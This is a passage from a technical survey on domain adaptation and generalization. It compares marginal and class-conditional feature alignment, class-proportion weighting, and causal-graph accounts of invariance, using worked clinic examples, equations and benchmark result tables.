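In object counting, the equivalent of the class proportions is close to what the model has to predict. A network that counts people in a photograph typically estimates a density for each part of the image and adds these up. If one city's photographs contain more densely crowded areas than another's, forcing both cities' features to have the same overall distribution can hide that difference.

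*Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides images into background and one or more levels of crowd density, and aligns features only within each level. The levels are determined by human annotations in the source and by the network's own predicted densities in the target. Each level has its own discriminator, and another loss encourages the predictions for the parts to add up to the prediction for the whole image.

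They compared several versions on the two parts of ShanghaiTech, a crowd-counting dataset whose part A has denser crowds than part B. The figures are mean absolute errors in the number of people per image.

| Method | A to B | B to A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 31.6 | 169.4 |
| Alignment of all features together | 43.5 | 130.7 |
| Alignment within background and foreground | 41.3 | 125.2 |
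| Alignment within density levels, without the additional loss | 26.5 | 151.6 |
| Alignment within density levels, with the additional loss | 17.8 | 108.8 |
| Training on target labels | 5.8 | 86.8 |

Aligning all features together increased the error when adapting from A to B but reduced it from B to A, so a difference in density doesn't always make marginal alignment harmful. The full method had the lowest error of the adaptation methods in both directions, but the reason is unclear. Without the additional loss, alignment within density levels was better than aligning all features together in one direction and worse in the other. Liang and colleagues also found that the loss had almost no effect in a short matched test, so they don't credit it with the improvement.

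Comparisons with other published methods are mixed too. One earlier method had an error of 12.6 from A to B. Another variant trains without target images, using two altered views of each source image. It cut the error from 216.3 to 90.5 when the source was foggy scenes and the target was snowy ones, but the error rose from 31.3 to 37.2 from snowy to foggy.

### With no target data

In domain generalization the learner has no target predictions from which to estimate weights. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, propose a method for this setting, RC-ALIGN, that addresses changes in both P(Y) and P(X|Y). They start from a bound on the risk in a held-out domain i, given the risk in a mixture of the other source domains, which they write as −i:

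$$R_i \le R_{-i} + \sum_c |\pi_i(c)-\pi_{-i}(c)|\,R_{-i,c} + L\sum_c \pi_i(c)\,W_1(P_{i,c},P_{-i,c})$$

Here π(c) is the share of class c, and R_{-i,c} is the risk within that class in the other sources. W₁ is the average distance the features of a class must move to turn one domain's distribution into the other's. L limits how fast the loss can change as the features move.

The middle term has the same form as the first term in the error decomposition above. A change in class proportions does little damage if the model has a low risk in every class, and a learner can work towards that without knowing the new proportions. RC-ALIGN uses the ordinary classification loss for this purpose. But that loss is an average over examples, so frequent classes dominate it. A rare class can therefore keep a high risk, which raises the model's error if that class is common in the new domain.

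For the last term, RC-ALIGN adds a loss that pulls each example's features towards the average features of its class in other domains, and away from those of other classes. At each training step, the method holds out one source domain, makes a trial update on the others using both losses, and then changes the model so that the trial update works well on the held-out domain. It also uses Manifold Mixup, which trains the model on blends of different examples' features.

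Yeom and colleagues prove that the sum of the W₁ distances is at most the alignment loss plus two other terms, one of which is the diameter of the feature space. As stated, this bound guarantees nothing, because the average distance that features have to move can never exceed the diameter. Their empirical evidence is more informative. On VLCS, a benchmark that combines four photograph collections, the alignment loss during training correlated at 0.69 with the difference between target and source error.

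RC-ALIGN was tested on versions of five benchmarks in which a few classes contain most of the examples and the class proportions differ between domains. The table gives average accuracy in percent on unseen domains. The results for the first three methods come from earlier work. CDANN is an adversarial method for conditional alignment.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | DANN | CDANN | RC-ALIGN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
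| VLCS | 76.3 | 77.5 | 76.6 | 79.1 |
| PACS | 97.1 | 96.5 | 96.1 | 98.4 |
| OfficeHome | 80.7 | 79.2 | 79.0 | 83.3 |
| TerraIncognita | 75.3 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 83.9 |
| DomainNet | 58.6 | 55.8 | 56.0 | 63.8 |

DANN was worse than ordinary training on four of the five, which fits the lower bound. But CDANN was worse on the same four, so differing class proportions can't be the only reason adversarial alignment did badly here. RC-ALIGN had the highest average accuracy on all five, although it led the best earlier method by only 0.9 to 2.1 points.

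Yeom and colleagues measured how much each component contributes on the standard version of VLCS. Ordinary training reached 77.5% accuracy. Adding the alignment loss raised this to 79.6%, holding out domains during training brought it to 80.2%, and Manifold Mixup brought it to 81.0%. The alignment loss accounts for most of the gain, but they did not repeat the comparison on the version with unequal classes, so it is unclear which component helps when the class proportions change.

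## When is matching P(X|Y) the safer choice?

Suppose the features φ have the same distribution within each class in every domain. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient in domain d is ill are then

$$\frac{P_d(\text{ill}\,|\,\varphi)}{P_d(\text{healthy}\,|\,\varphi)} = \frac{P(\varphi\,|\,\text{ill})}{P(\varphi\,|\,\text{healthy})}\cdot\frac{\pi_d}{1-\pi_d}$$

where π_d is the share of patients who are ill. Only the last factor depends on the domain. Moving to another domain therefore multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, and the order of patients from highest to lowest risk stays the same. Between clinics A and B that number is 1/9. If the share of ill patients is equal in both domains, P(Y|φ) doesn't change at all.

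Marginal alignment does not provide this protection, because it allows P(φ|Y) to change in any way that leaves the overall mixture unchanged. Between clinics A and D, for example, the order of patients reverses.

Even when class proportions shift, Li and colleagues expect P(Y|φ) to change little if φ is a strong predictor. Suppose a test is positive for 99% of ill people and 1% of healthy people. If the share of ill patients falls from 50% to 10%, the probability of illness after a positive test falls only from 99% to 92%.

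All of this holds whether X causes Y or Y causes X, but it requires P(φ|Y) to match in the target as well as in the sources. Most of the difficulties below come from that requirement.

### Why label-flipping features don't survive

With two classes, the covariance between a feature f and the label is

$$\text{cov}(f,Y) = \pi(1-\pi)\,\big(E[f\,|\,Y=1]-E[f\,|\,Y=0]\big)$$

Matching P(X|Y) fixes both averages in the bracket, so the correlation has the same sign in every matched domain. Between clinics A and D, the symptom's frequency changes by 0.6 within each class, so the class-by-class penalty is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, even though the marginal penalty is zero.

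There is an exception with three or more classes. Suppose a feature averages 0 in healthy patients, 1 in patients with flu and −1 in patients with colds. Its correlation with "healthy" is negative where flu is more common than colds and positive where colds are more common, even though P(φ|Y) is the same. This kind of sign change comes only from the class proportions, so the class weights from the previous section can correct it.

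### Guessed labels can hide the mismatch

In domain adaptation, unlike domain generalization, one of the domains to be matched has no labels, so many methods use the classifier's predictions instead. *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced CDAN, which uses these predictions because ordinary adversarial methods can struggle with distributions that have several clusters, such as one per class.

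In the two-interval example with the harmful φ, a conditional penalty that uses guessed labels is zero even though every target guess is wrong. The source classifier predicts 1 when φ is above 1/2, so φ is uniform on [1/2, 1] both for source inputs with the label 1 and for target inputs with the guess 1. The other class matches too. With true labels, the penalty for class 1 would compare [1/2, 1] in the source with [0, 1/2] in the target, which overlap only at a point.

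In that example the guesses came from φ itself, so they could only confirm it. Guesses from some other source of information are less circular, but their errors still distort the match. Suppose two classes are equally common, a share e of the guesses is wrong in each class, and the errors are unrelated to φ given the true label. Let s₁ and s₀ be a symptom's frequency among the ill and the healthy in the source, and t₁ and t₀ the same frequencies in the target. The patients whom the classifier guesses to be ill have the symptom with frequency (1 − e)t₁ + e·t₀. Matching the guessed classes to the source classes then requires

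$$t_1-t_0 = \frac{s_1-s_0}{1-2e}$$

If the source gap is 0.6 and 10% of the guesses are wrong, the penalty pushes the target gap to 0.75, which is too wide but has the right sign. If 80% of the guesses are wrong, a perfect match would require a target gap of −1, meaning that all healthy people and no ill people would have the feature.

### Matching the classes without target labels

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components*, found conditions under which guesses are unnecessary. They assume that Y causes X and allow both P(Y) and P(X|Y) to change. Their method searches for a linear φ and a set of class proportions, P_new, such that the reweighted source has the same overall feature distribution as the target. Written out by class, a perfect match means that

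$$\sum_c \big[P_{\text{new}}(c)\,P_S(\varphi|c)-P_T(c)\,P_T(\varphi|c)\big]=0$$

If the brackets for different classes are linearly independent, they can't cancel one another, so each one must be zero. Summing a bracket over all values of φ then gives P_new(c) = P_T(c), so P_S(φ|c) = P_T(φ|c). Matching the reweighted marginals therefore matches the class-conditional distributions and recovers the target's class proportions.

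Clinics A and D violate the condition because the change in one class offsets the change in the other. With two classes and a single yes/no feature, the condition holds only if the feature's rate within each class is already the same in both domains. A richer φ can satisfy it, but checking whether it does requires the target's P(φ|Y), so Li and colleagues call the assumptions behind this approach untestable.

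Gong and colleagues also bound the discrepancy between the joint distributions when the marginals don't match exactly. Let J be the remaining squared discrepancy between the marginals, and let θ be the angle between two vectors in the kernel's feature space, each representing the change in one of two classes. If θ is at most 90 degrees, the squared discrepancy between the joint distributions is at most J. For larger angles, the bound is 2J/sin²θ, which is 8J at 150 degrees and grows without limit as the vectors approach opposite directions.

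Few features may be exactly invariant, so a more flexible version of the method lets each class's features differ between domains by a shift and a change of scale. It estimates both and penalises large corrections. Features that match after this correction are the "transferable components" of the title. Another term keeps φ informative about the label in the source, since a constant φ would otherwise match perfectly.

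### Methods for several labelled sources

With labels in every source, Li and colleagues could penalise differences within classes directly. Let μ_j^s be the kernel average of class j in source s, and let bars denote averages over the m sources. Their two alignment terms are

$$\Psi_{\text{class}}=\frac1m\sum_{s}\sum_j\|\mu_j^s-\bar\mu_j\|^2,\qquad \Psi_{\text{pool}}=\frac1m\sum_s\|\mu_N^s-\bar\mu_N\|^2$$

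where μ_N^s is the plain average of the class averages in source s, so that every class counts equally. The full objective is

$$\max_\varphi\;\frac{\text{spread between classes}}{\gamma\,\Psi_{\text{class}}+\alpha\,\Psi_{\text{pool}}+\text{spread within classes}}$$

The numerator measures how far the class averages lie from the overall average, and the last term measures how far examples lie from their own class average. The method uses a validation set to choose γ and α. Because φ is linear in the kernel's feature space, it can be found by solving a standard eigenvalue problem, without adversarial training.

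On the photograph benchmark VLCS, with three source domains and one unseen target, this method averaged 69.5% accuracy across the four possible targets. Scatter component analysis, which also separates the classes but matches P(X), averaged 58.6%, and kernel principal component analysis, which aligns nothing, averaged 62.9%. All three used the same pre-computed image features and a nearest-neighbour classifier, so this is a fairly direct comparison of matching P(X|Y) with matching P(X), though the benchmark is small and the features are old.

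Li and colleagues' guarantee for the target holds only if the target has the same class proportions as the pooled training data. *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks* (2018), from largely the same group, presents the adversarial version, which is the C-DANN of the first section. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021) say in *Domain Generalization under Conditional and Label Shifts via Variational Bayesian Inference* that C-DANN assumes P(Y) doesn't change. Mahajan and colleagues place multidomain discriminant analysis, a 2019 method by Hu and colleagues, in the same family because it also aims for features that are independent of the domain given the class.

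Liu and colleagues drop the assumption that P(Y) is fixed. Their encoder takes an image and its label and outputs a Gaussian distribution over features. One loss pulls these distributions towards a shared Gaussian, which makes them similar across domains. A separate decoder for each domain reconstructs the image from the features, and the method then adjusts the final classifier's probabilities to the domain's class proportions. The shared Gaussian is normally the same for all classes, so if the first loss reached zero, the features would contain no information about the image or its label. The reconstruction and classification losses have to prevent that.

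A test image has no label to give the encoder, so another network predicts one, which brings back the problem of relying on guessed labels. On VLCS, the method reached an average accuracy of 76.9%, or 73.7% without the adjustment for class proportions, compared with 69.6% for the adversarial method. On PACS, which combines photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, the corresponding figures were 77.6%, 74.6% and 68.9%. The adjustment therefore accounts for less than half of the improvement over the adversarial method, and the rest could come from any of the other differences between the two. The adjustment also requires the target domain's class proportions, which aren't available for a truly unseen domain.

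### Conditionally invariant components

*Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* makes the most developed case for conditional alignment. In it, Wu and colleagues combine several labelled sources with an unlabelled target. A conditionally invariant component is a feature that helps predict the label and has the same distribution within each class in every source and the target. Such components arise naturally when Y causes X and some of Y's effects on X are the same in every domain.

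The conditional invariant penalty (CIP) looks for them in the sources alone. With M sources and L classes, it minimises

$$\frac1M\sum_m \hat\varepsilon_m(g\circ\varphi)+\frac{\lambda}{LM^2}\sum_{y}\sum_{m\neq m'}D\big(\hat P_m(\varphi|y),\hat P_{m'}(\varphi|y)\big)$$

where g is the classifier on top of φ, ε̂_m is its error in source m, and D can be the maximum mean discrepancy or simply the squared difference between averages.

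CIP can still do badly when class proportions change, so Wu and colleagues add importance weights in a version called IW-CIP:

1. Train a classifier with CIP.
2. Use its confusion matrix in each source and its predictions in the target to estimate the class weights, as in the previous section.
3. Train φ and the classifier again with the same penalty, but weight each source example by its class.

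For any classifier on φ, they prove that

$$\varepsilon_T \le \text{weighted source error}+\text{error in the weights}+\Psi(\varphi)$$

Within a class, a classifier on φ may give a particular prediction at different rates in the target and in a source. Ψ(φ) is the largest that this difference can be for any class and any source. If φ is exactly invariant and the weights are right, the weighted source error equals the target error. Wu and colleagues see no reason to expect an improvement from repeating steps 2 and 3 until the weights settle, as IWDAN does. The second classifier has the same penalty as the first and may be less accurate on the sources, which would make its confusion matrix a worse basis for the weights.

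The learner can't measure Ψ, because it involves the target's P(φ|Y). In a linear model with Gaussian noise where Y causes X, Wu and colleagues can bound Ψ from the differences among the sources if the target shifts only in directions in which the sources already differ. If the shifts are random, the number of sources must grow at least in proportion to the number of directions that can shift. The same limitation applies to matching marginals when the target is unseen, and labels in the sources don't remove it.

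### What the weights add in experiments

One synthetic problem has nine inputs, three of which are invariant. Half of the source cases are positive, but only 10% of the target cases are, so always predicting "negative" would be right on about 90% of target cases. CIP was right on 75.7% of them and IW-CIP on 90.4%. IW-CIP's accuracy on the balanced source was only 50.3%, so it had reached its higher target accuracy by predicting "negative" almost every time. Training on target labels gave 92.9%, so the inputs do allow slightly better predictions than that.

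On rotated MNIST digits, Wu and colleagues removed half of one class from the target, and CIP reached 94.9% accuracy both with importance weights (IW-CIP) and without them. They also trained classifiers to detect smiling in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where half of the people smiled in the sources and either 75% or 25% in the target. In three versions of this task, the weights raised CIP's accuracy from 88.3% to 90.3%, from 89.7% to 90.6% and from 93.3% to 94.3%. Ordinary training with the same weights reached 90.1%, 90.9% and 94.4%. The gain on CelebA therefore came from the weights, and the conditional penalty added almost nothing to the final classifier, although the weights were estimated from CIP's predictions.

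### Detecting a failure without target labels

A conditionally invariant classifier can also serve as a check on other methods. Suppose class proportions don't change. The error rate of an invariant classifier, a, is then the same in the source and the target, so source labels are enough to estimate it. Now take some other classifier h, for instance one from marginal alignment. In any domain, the rate at which h disagrees with the invariant classifier differs from h's own error rate by at most a. If D_S and D_T are the disagreement rates in the source and the target, Wu and colleagues obtain

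$$\varepsilon_T(h)\ge \varepsilon_S(h)+D_T-D_S-2a$$

Every term on the right can be measured. Applying the same argument to the target alone gives ε_T(h) ≥ D_T − a, which is simpler and never weaker, because D_S is at least ε_S(h) − a. For example, suppose a is 0.1 and h is perfect in the source but wrong about every case in a two-class target. Then D_S is 0.1 and D_T is 0.9. The published bound shows that h's target error is at least 0.6, and the simpler one raises this to 0.8.

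The check's usefulness depends on how accurate the invariant classifier is. In a synthetic problem where CIP's accuracy was about 82%, the published bound was valid but far too loose to be useful. Wu and colleagues then applied it only to the inputs on which CIP was most confident, where it was tight enough to show that some versions of marginal alignment were right less than half the time. On MNIST, where CIP reached about 90% in the target and over 99% in the sources, the bound followed the true accuracy closely over the whole target. A low score on the confident inputs is good evidence of failure, but a model that scores well on them may still fail on the rest.

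### JointDIP

The same idea can improve marginal alignment during training. Wu and colleagues call marginal alignment "domain invariant projection", or DIP, and their extension is JointDIP. It first obtains invariant features φ_inv from CIP. It then learns a new φ from one source and the target by minimising

$$\varepsilon_S(g\circ\varphi)+\lambda\,D\big(P_S(\varphi,\varphi_{\text{inv}}),\,P_T(\varphi,\varphi_{\text{inv}})\big)$$

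The invariant features substitute for the missing target labels. Suppose clinics A and D also use a blood test that is positive for 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy at both clinics, and that the test and the symptom are independent within each class. At both clinics, half of the patients have the symptom and half test positive, so neither marginal differs. But 37% of patients at A have both, compared with 13% at D. The joint penalty therefore excludes the symptom without labels from clinic D.

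Wu and colleagues prove that JointDIP's features are conditionally invariant between the source and the target under assumptions that include equally common classes, a linear φ and labels that cause the inputs. A linear φ_inv is sufficient if it has a different average in every class. If φ also has at least as many dimensions as φ_inv, JointDIP's classifier is at least as accurate in the target as the best classifier built on φ_inv alone. It can be more accurate because φ only has to match between one source and the target, whereas CIP excludes anything that varies among the sources.

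A synthetic test had 18 inputs, of which six had shifted averages, six were label-flipping and six were invariant. Marginal alignment from one source was right on 34.5% of target cases, worse than guessing, while CIP reached 81.8% and JointDIP 85.4%. JointDIP put little weight on the label-flipping inputs but made some use of the shifted ones, which CIP mostly ignored.

Their tests on images covered four datasets:

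- In MNIST, the task was to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Each domain had a different rotation, and a white bar in the corner had a correlation of 0.8 with the label in the last source and −0.8 in the target.
- In CelebA I to III, whether a photograph was in colour correlated positively with smiling in the last source and the target, while an open mouth changed from a positive correlation to an equally strong negative one.
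- Camelyon17 kept its natural differences between hospitals.
- In DomainNet, which has six image styles, the task was to distinguish furniture from mammals, and each style in turn was the target.

The table gives target accuracy in percent, averaged over the six targets for DomainNet. Ordinary training and CIP used all the sources. DIP and JointDIP used only the last source on MNIST and CelebA, but all the sources on the other two datasets.

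| Dataset | Ordinary training | CIP | DIP | JointDIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 88.7 | 89.1 | 91.0 | 93.5 |
| CelebA I | 77.2 | 76.6 | 82.0 | 87.3 |
| CelebA II | 83.6 | 83.7 | 90.6 | 90.4 |
| CelebA III | 89.6 | 89.7 | 82.0 | 88.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 71.1 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| DomainNet | 80.5 | 80.3 | 82.6 | 82.6 |

CIP's accuracy was always within a point of ordinary training on the pooled sources, so conditional alignment of the sources made little difference by itself on these datasets. It was more useful as part of JointDIP, especially on CelebA I, where JointDIP beat DIP by 5.3 points.

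The comparisons with marginal alignment are mixed. DIP beat CIP on every row except CelebA III, including tasks with deliberate label-flipping features. On CelebA II, training on the last source alone reached 90.3%, so neither alignment method added much. DIP and JointDIP tied on average on DomainNet, but JointDIP was ahead by 6.1 points on paintings and DIP by 9.9 points on infographics, where DIP's results varied a lot between runs.

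On Camelyon17, the 1.5-point difference between DIP and JointDIP is much smaller than the variation between runs. Their lead over CIP is confounded by colour augmentation, which they used and CIP did not. The unlabelled target images in these runs were mostly free of tumours, while half the test images contained tumours. When Wu and colleagues aligned with the test images themselves, without using their labels, DIP's accuracy rose to 88.7% and JointDIP's to 91.9%. Differing class proportions could explain part of that rise, though the two sets of images also came from different slides.

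### A perfect conditional match that fails

Conditional invariance across the sources doesn't guarantee a good classifier for a new domain, and the penalty can even exclude the right features. Mahajan and colleagues show both problems with two inputs,

$$x_1=x_c+\alpha,\qquad x_2=\alpha$$

The label is 1 when x_c is at least 0. The constant α and the range of x_c within each class both depend on the domain.

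| | α | x_c when Y = 1 | x_c when Y = 0 | x_1 when Y = 1 | x_1 when Y = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Source 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Target | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

All the distributions are uniform. The input x_1 has the same distribution within each class in both sources, so φ = x_1 has no conditional penalty. Predicting 1 when x_1 is above 1.5 classifies every source example correctly. In the target, this rule is right for all the negatives but only a quarter of the positives, so its accuracy is 62.5% when the classes are equally common. Any threshold between 1 and 2 is perfect in the sources, but the best one reaches only 75% in the target.

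The right feature is x_1 − x_2, which equals x_c and allows perfect accuracy in all three domains. But its average within each class differs by 1 between the two sources, so the conditional penalty rules it out. Marginal alignment fails in the same way here because, when the classes are equally common, x_1 has the same overall distribution in both sources and x_c doesn't.

The earlier derivation still holds, because P(x_1|Y) is different in the target. The example adds a case where P(Y|x_c) is stable everywhere but P(x_c|Y) is not. This often happens when a feature causes the label and the feature's distribution changes. In the earlier example with age, the share of older patients rises from 64% to 91% among the ill and from 8% to 33% among the healthy. Class-by-class matching would therefore reject age too, although the risk at each age never changed. This supports part of the common rule: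 when X causes Y and P(Y|X) is stable but noisy, conditional alignment can be as harmful as marginal alignment.

For real data, Mahajan and colleagues describe the cause as a change in the mix of objects within a class. An object is what several inputs have in common, such as the person in photographs taken from different angles. Two hospitals may both have patients with pneumonia, but their patients may differ in build, and the relevant parts of their X-rays may differ too. If the stable features have the same distribution within each class in all domains, this objection no longer applies, and Mahajan and colleagues prove that conditional invariance then leads to a classifier that generalises.

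An experiment by Mahajan and colleagues on synthetic "slab" data is a reason for caution about relying on that proof in practice. One feature had a simple linear relation to the label, with no noise in one source and 10% noise in the other, but was pure noise in the target. The other feature had a more complicated relation to the label that stayed the same in all three domains. Although its distribution within each class was similar in the two sources, three conditional methods reached only 55.9%, 58.9% and 64.7% accuracy in the target, compared with 57.6% for ordinary training. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that the network learns the simple feature first and then shifts it enough to satisfy the penalty.

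### Matching objects instead of classes

Their remedy is to compare inputs from the same object across domains. The objective adds a distance for each such pair to the classification loss:

$$\text{classification loss}+\lambda\sum_{\text{pairs}}\text{dist}\big(\varphi(x_j),\varphi(x_k)\big)$$

In the example with x_1 and x_2, an object with x_c = 1 has x_1 = 2 in the first source and x_1 = 3 in the second, so this penalty rules out x_1. The difference x_1 − x_2 is 1 in both sources, so it incurs no penalty no matter how the mix of objects changes. On the slab data, pairing inputs that had the same value of the stable feature raised target accuracy to 77.8%.

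Usually nobody knows which inputs share an object. Mahajan and colleagues developed MatchDG for this case. It starts with random pairs of inputs from the same class in different domains, and trains φ to bring each pair together and push different classes apart. It periodically replaces each input's partner with the nearest input of the same class in another domain. Once φ has converged, a second phase trains the classifier with the distance penalty on the final pairs. The method relies on inputs of the same class having more similar causal features than inputs of different classes.

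Rotated images provide a test because each image exists at every angle, so the true pairs are known. The targets were images at 0 and 90 degrees. Matching random pairs within a class is close to ordinary conditional alignment, since it pulls the whole class together. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Images | Source angles | Ordinary training | Random pairs | MatchDG | True pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
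| Digits | 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 | 93.0 | 93.4 | 95.1 | 96.0 |
| Digits | 30, 45 | 59.7 | 63.8 | 69.7 | 80.4 |
| Clothing | 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 | 77.9 | 77.0 | 80.9 | 81.6 |
| Clothing | 30, 45 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 33.0 | 41.8 |

True pairs helped most when the source domains covered few rotation angles, and MatchDG achieved about half of that gain. MatchDG's first phase found the true partner for 29% of digits and 18% of clothing images, compared with 16% and 2% with features from ordinary training.

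Chest X-rays were harder. Mahajan and colleagues moved all the healthy training images downwards, so that position predicted the label in the sources but not in the target. With RSNA as the target, ordinary training reached 55.1% and MatchDG 58.2%. Adding pairs of original and altered images, which certainly show the same patient, raised MatchDG's result to 64.3%. With CheXpert as the target, ordinary training reached 60.9%, MatchDG 59.0% and MatchDG with the added pairs 60.6%. Better pairs seem to matter more than the matching itself, and they are difficult to find in medical data.

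### Lost features, small groups and continuous labels

Conditional alignment also removes features that vary between domains but would help in the target. In the synthetic test with 18 inputs, training on target labels gave 97.9% accuracy, 16 points more than CIP. The label-flipping inputs were the least noisy, so a model that learned their sign in the target could use them to predict accurately. The loss is smaller when many invariant inputs remain. In one linear model, Wu and colleagues prove that the gap between the best invariant classifier and the best possible one shrinks exponentially as the number of unshifted inputs grows.

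Adding sources has a drawback for the same reason, since each new source can eliminate more features. Wu and colleagues suggest that a subset of the sources may sometimes work better, but how to choose it without target labels is an open problem.

Small groups make the penalty unreliable. PACS has seven classes and, by Liu and colleagues' count, includes 816 sketches of horses but only 80 of houses. The full DomainNet has 345 classes, so comparing every pair of five sources within each class takes 3,450 comparisons. A training batch with 32 images per source has no images for most classes, so the penalty measures mostly sampling noise, or nothing.

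This problem is most severe with continuous labels, because two patients rarely have the same blood pressure. Gong and colleagues write their matching condition as an integral that could cover continuous labels, but they work out the method only for discrete ones. One workaround is to divide the label into ranges and match within each, as the crowd-counting method did with density levels. If the ranges are wide, the labels within a range can still be distributed differently in each domain, and matching within it then has the same flaw as marginal alignment on a smaller scale. Narrower ranges reduce that error but contain fewer examples.

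## What if the label and the nuisance features share a cause?

So far, the input has mostly been a single variable that either causes the label or results from it. Real inputs also contain nuisance features, such as lighting or writing style, that shouldn't affect the prediction. For example, a photograph of a retina shows signs of disease but also traces of the camera that took it. If clinics with sicker patients own newer cameras, the camera is correlated with the disease even though neither causes the other. That correlation may be weaker or absent in another region.

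Networks readily learn such correlations. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) covers cases where the data's source is associated with the label and that association then changes. Performance after the change never came close to performance before it at any point during ordinary training, so stopping training at a better moment would not have helped.

In *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022), Wang and Veitch build a causal model of this situation to work out which kind of alignment suits which problem.

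### A common cause that nobody observes

In their model, an unobserved variable U influences both the label Y and the nuisance Z, either directly or through other features. Domains differ only in how often each value of U occurs:

$$P_d(X,Y,Z)=\sum_u P(X,Y,Z\,|\,U=u)\,P_d(U=u)$$

For example, let U be whether a patient came by referral or for a routine check. Suppose 80% of referred patients have an eye disease and 60% of referred patients are photographed with a new camera. For routine patients, the figures are 20% and 40%. Within each group, the camera is unrelated to the disease. The disease leaves a visible lesion in 80% of those who have it, and 20% of healthy patients have a similar mark. Clinics F and G differ only in their share of referred patients.

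| | Clinic F | Clinic G |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of patients who came by referral | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Share who are ill | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| New camera, among the ill | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| New camera, among the healthy | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Lesion, among the ill | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Lesion, among the healthy | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Lesion, overall | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Probability of illness given a lesion | 0.65 | 0.89 |

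A single change in U has altered P(Y), P(X), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X), so none of the standard names for shifts describes it. But the lesion's frequency within each class has not changed.

We would like φ to keep the lesion and drop the camera. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give this aim a precise form. Let X(z) be the input we would have seen if the nuisance had taken the value z and nothing else had changed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if

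$$f(X(z))=f(X(z')) \quad\text{for all } z, z'$$

In other words, the same patient photographed with the other camera would get the same prediction. We can't check this directly in ordinary data, because each patient appears with only one of the cameras. Instead, we can test for statistical patterns that an invariant φ must produce, which depend on the causal graph.

### Three graphs, three invariances

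Wang and Veitch allow three graphs.

In the anticausal graph, the label causes the stable features, as when an eye disease changes how the retina looks in a photograph. A common cause affects both the label and the nuisance features.

In the confounded-outcome graph, the stable features cause the label, and the common cause also affects the label directly. Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful. Books may attract more positive reviews than other products, and people who buy books may also be quicker to click "helpful". The type of product is then a common cause of the nuisance (the review's sentiment) and the label (its helpfulness).

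In the confounded-descendant graph, the stable features again cause the label, but the label affects the nuisance features. In medical testing, for example, age might affect the risk of a disease and the disease might affect a test result, while the kind of patient a clinic attracts influences both age and the test result. This common cause affects the label only through the stable features.

Theorem 10 in Wang and Veitch's paper gives the pattern that a counterfactually invariant φ must satisfy in each graph.

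| Graph | Example | Required invariance | Method with that aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anticausal | Retinal photographs | φ independent of the domain given Y | Conditional alignment |
| Confounded outcome | Helpfulness of reviews | φ independent of the domain | Marginal alignment |
| Confounded descendant | Medical tests | Y independent of the domain given φ | Invariant risk minimization |

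We can derive these by tracing paths through the graphs. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) set out the standard rules in *When Shift Happens*. Information flows along a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C unless we hold B fixed, which blocks the path. A collider A → B ← C blocks the path unless we hold B, or something B causes, fixed.

In the anticausal graph, the only route from the domain to the stable features is

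$$\text{domain} \to U \to Y \to \varphi$$

This path is a chain, so holding Y fixed blocks it, which makes φ independent of the domain given Y. When Y is not held fixed, the path is open and the overall frequency of lesions can differ between domains, as it does between F and G.

In the confounded-outcome graph the route is

$$\text{domain} \to U \to Y \leftarrow \varphi$$

Y is now a collider on the path between the domain and the features φ. If we don't condition on Y, the path is blocked and P(φ) is the same in every domain. Matching within classes conditions on Y and opens the path, so conditional alignment would penalise the features it should keep.

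In the confounded-descendant graph, every open path from the domain to the label runs through the stable features, so Y is independent of the domain given φ. P(φ) may still change, because U may influence the stable features.

### The right features without a stable predictor

Marginal alignment fits only the confounded-outcome graph. The stable features cause the label in that graph, which gives the common rule some support. But the usual argument for the rule doesn't apply, because it relies on a stable P(Y|X). Here P(Y|X) is not stable, since U affects Y directly.

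This limits what even a perfect φ can achieve. Suppose half of the reviews for each type of product are detailed and half are brief. Book buyers find 80% of detailed reviews and 40% of brief ones helpful, while for clothes buyers the figures are 30% and 60%. On a website where 90% of reviews are about books, readers find 75% of detailed reviews and 42% of brief ones helpful. On a website where 10% are about books, the figures are 35% and 58%. Half of the reviews are detailed on both websites, so the marginal penalty is zero, but the best prediction for each kind of review is reversed from one website to the other.

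Veitch and colleagues exclude this by also assuming that the effects of the stable features and of the common cause on Y are additive. If detail raised helpfulness by 30 points for both books and clothes, it would do so on every website. They also assume that P(Y) doesn't change and that the association between Y and Z is "purely spurious", meaning that the stable features and Z together contain all the input's information about Y. Under these assumptions, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest risk in training also has the lowest risk in the target among all such predictors. For the anticausal graph, they need only a fixed P(Y).

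### How the wrong penalty can make things worse

An unsuitable penalty can reduce accuracy, and Wang and Veitch point out that it can also increase the model's reliance on the nuisance features.

For example, we can fit a linear score, with weight β on the lesion and γ on the new camera, by least squares to equal numbers of patients from clinics F and G. Ordinary regression gives β = 0.59 and γ = 0.08. The camera's weight is small because its association with the disease is weak.

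Now require the score to have the same mean at both clinics. Lesions are 21.6 percentage points more common at G, and the new camera is 12 points more common, so

$$0.216\,\beta+0.12\,\gamma=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \gamma=-1.8\,\beta$$

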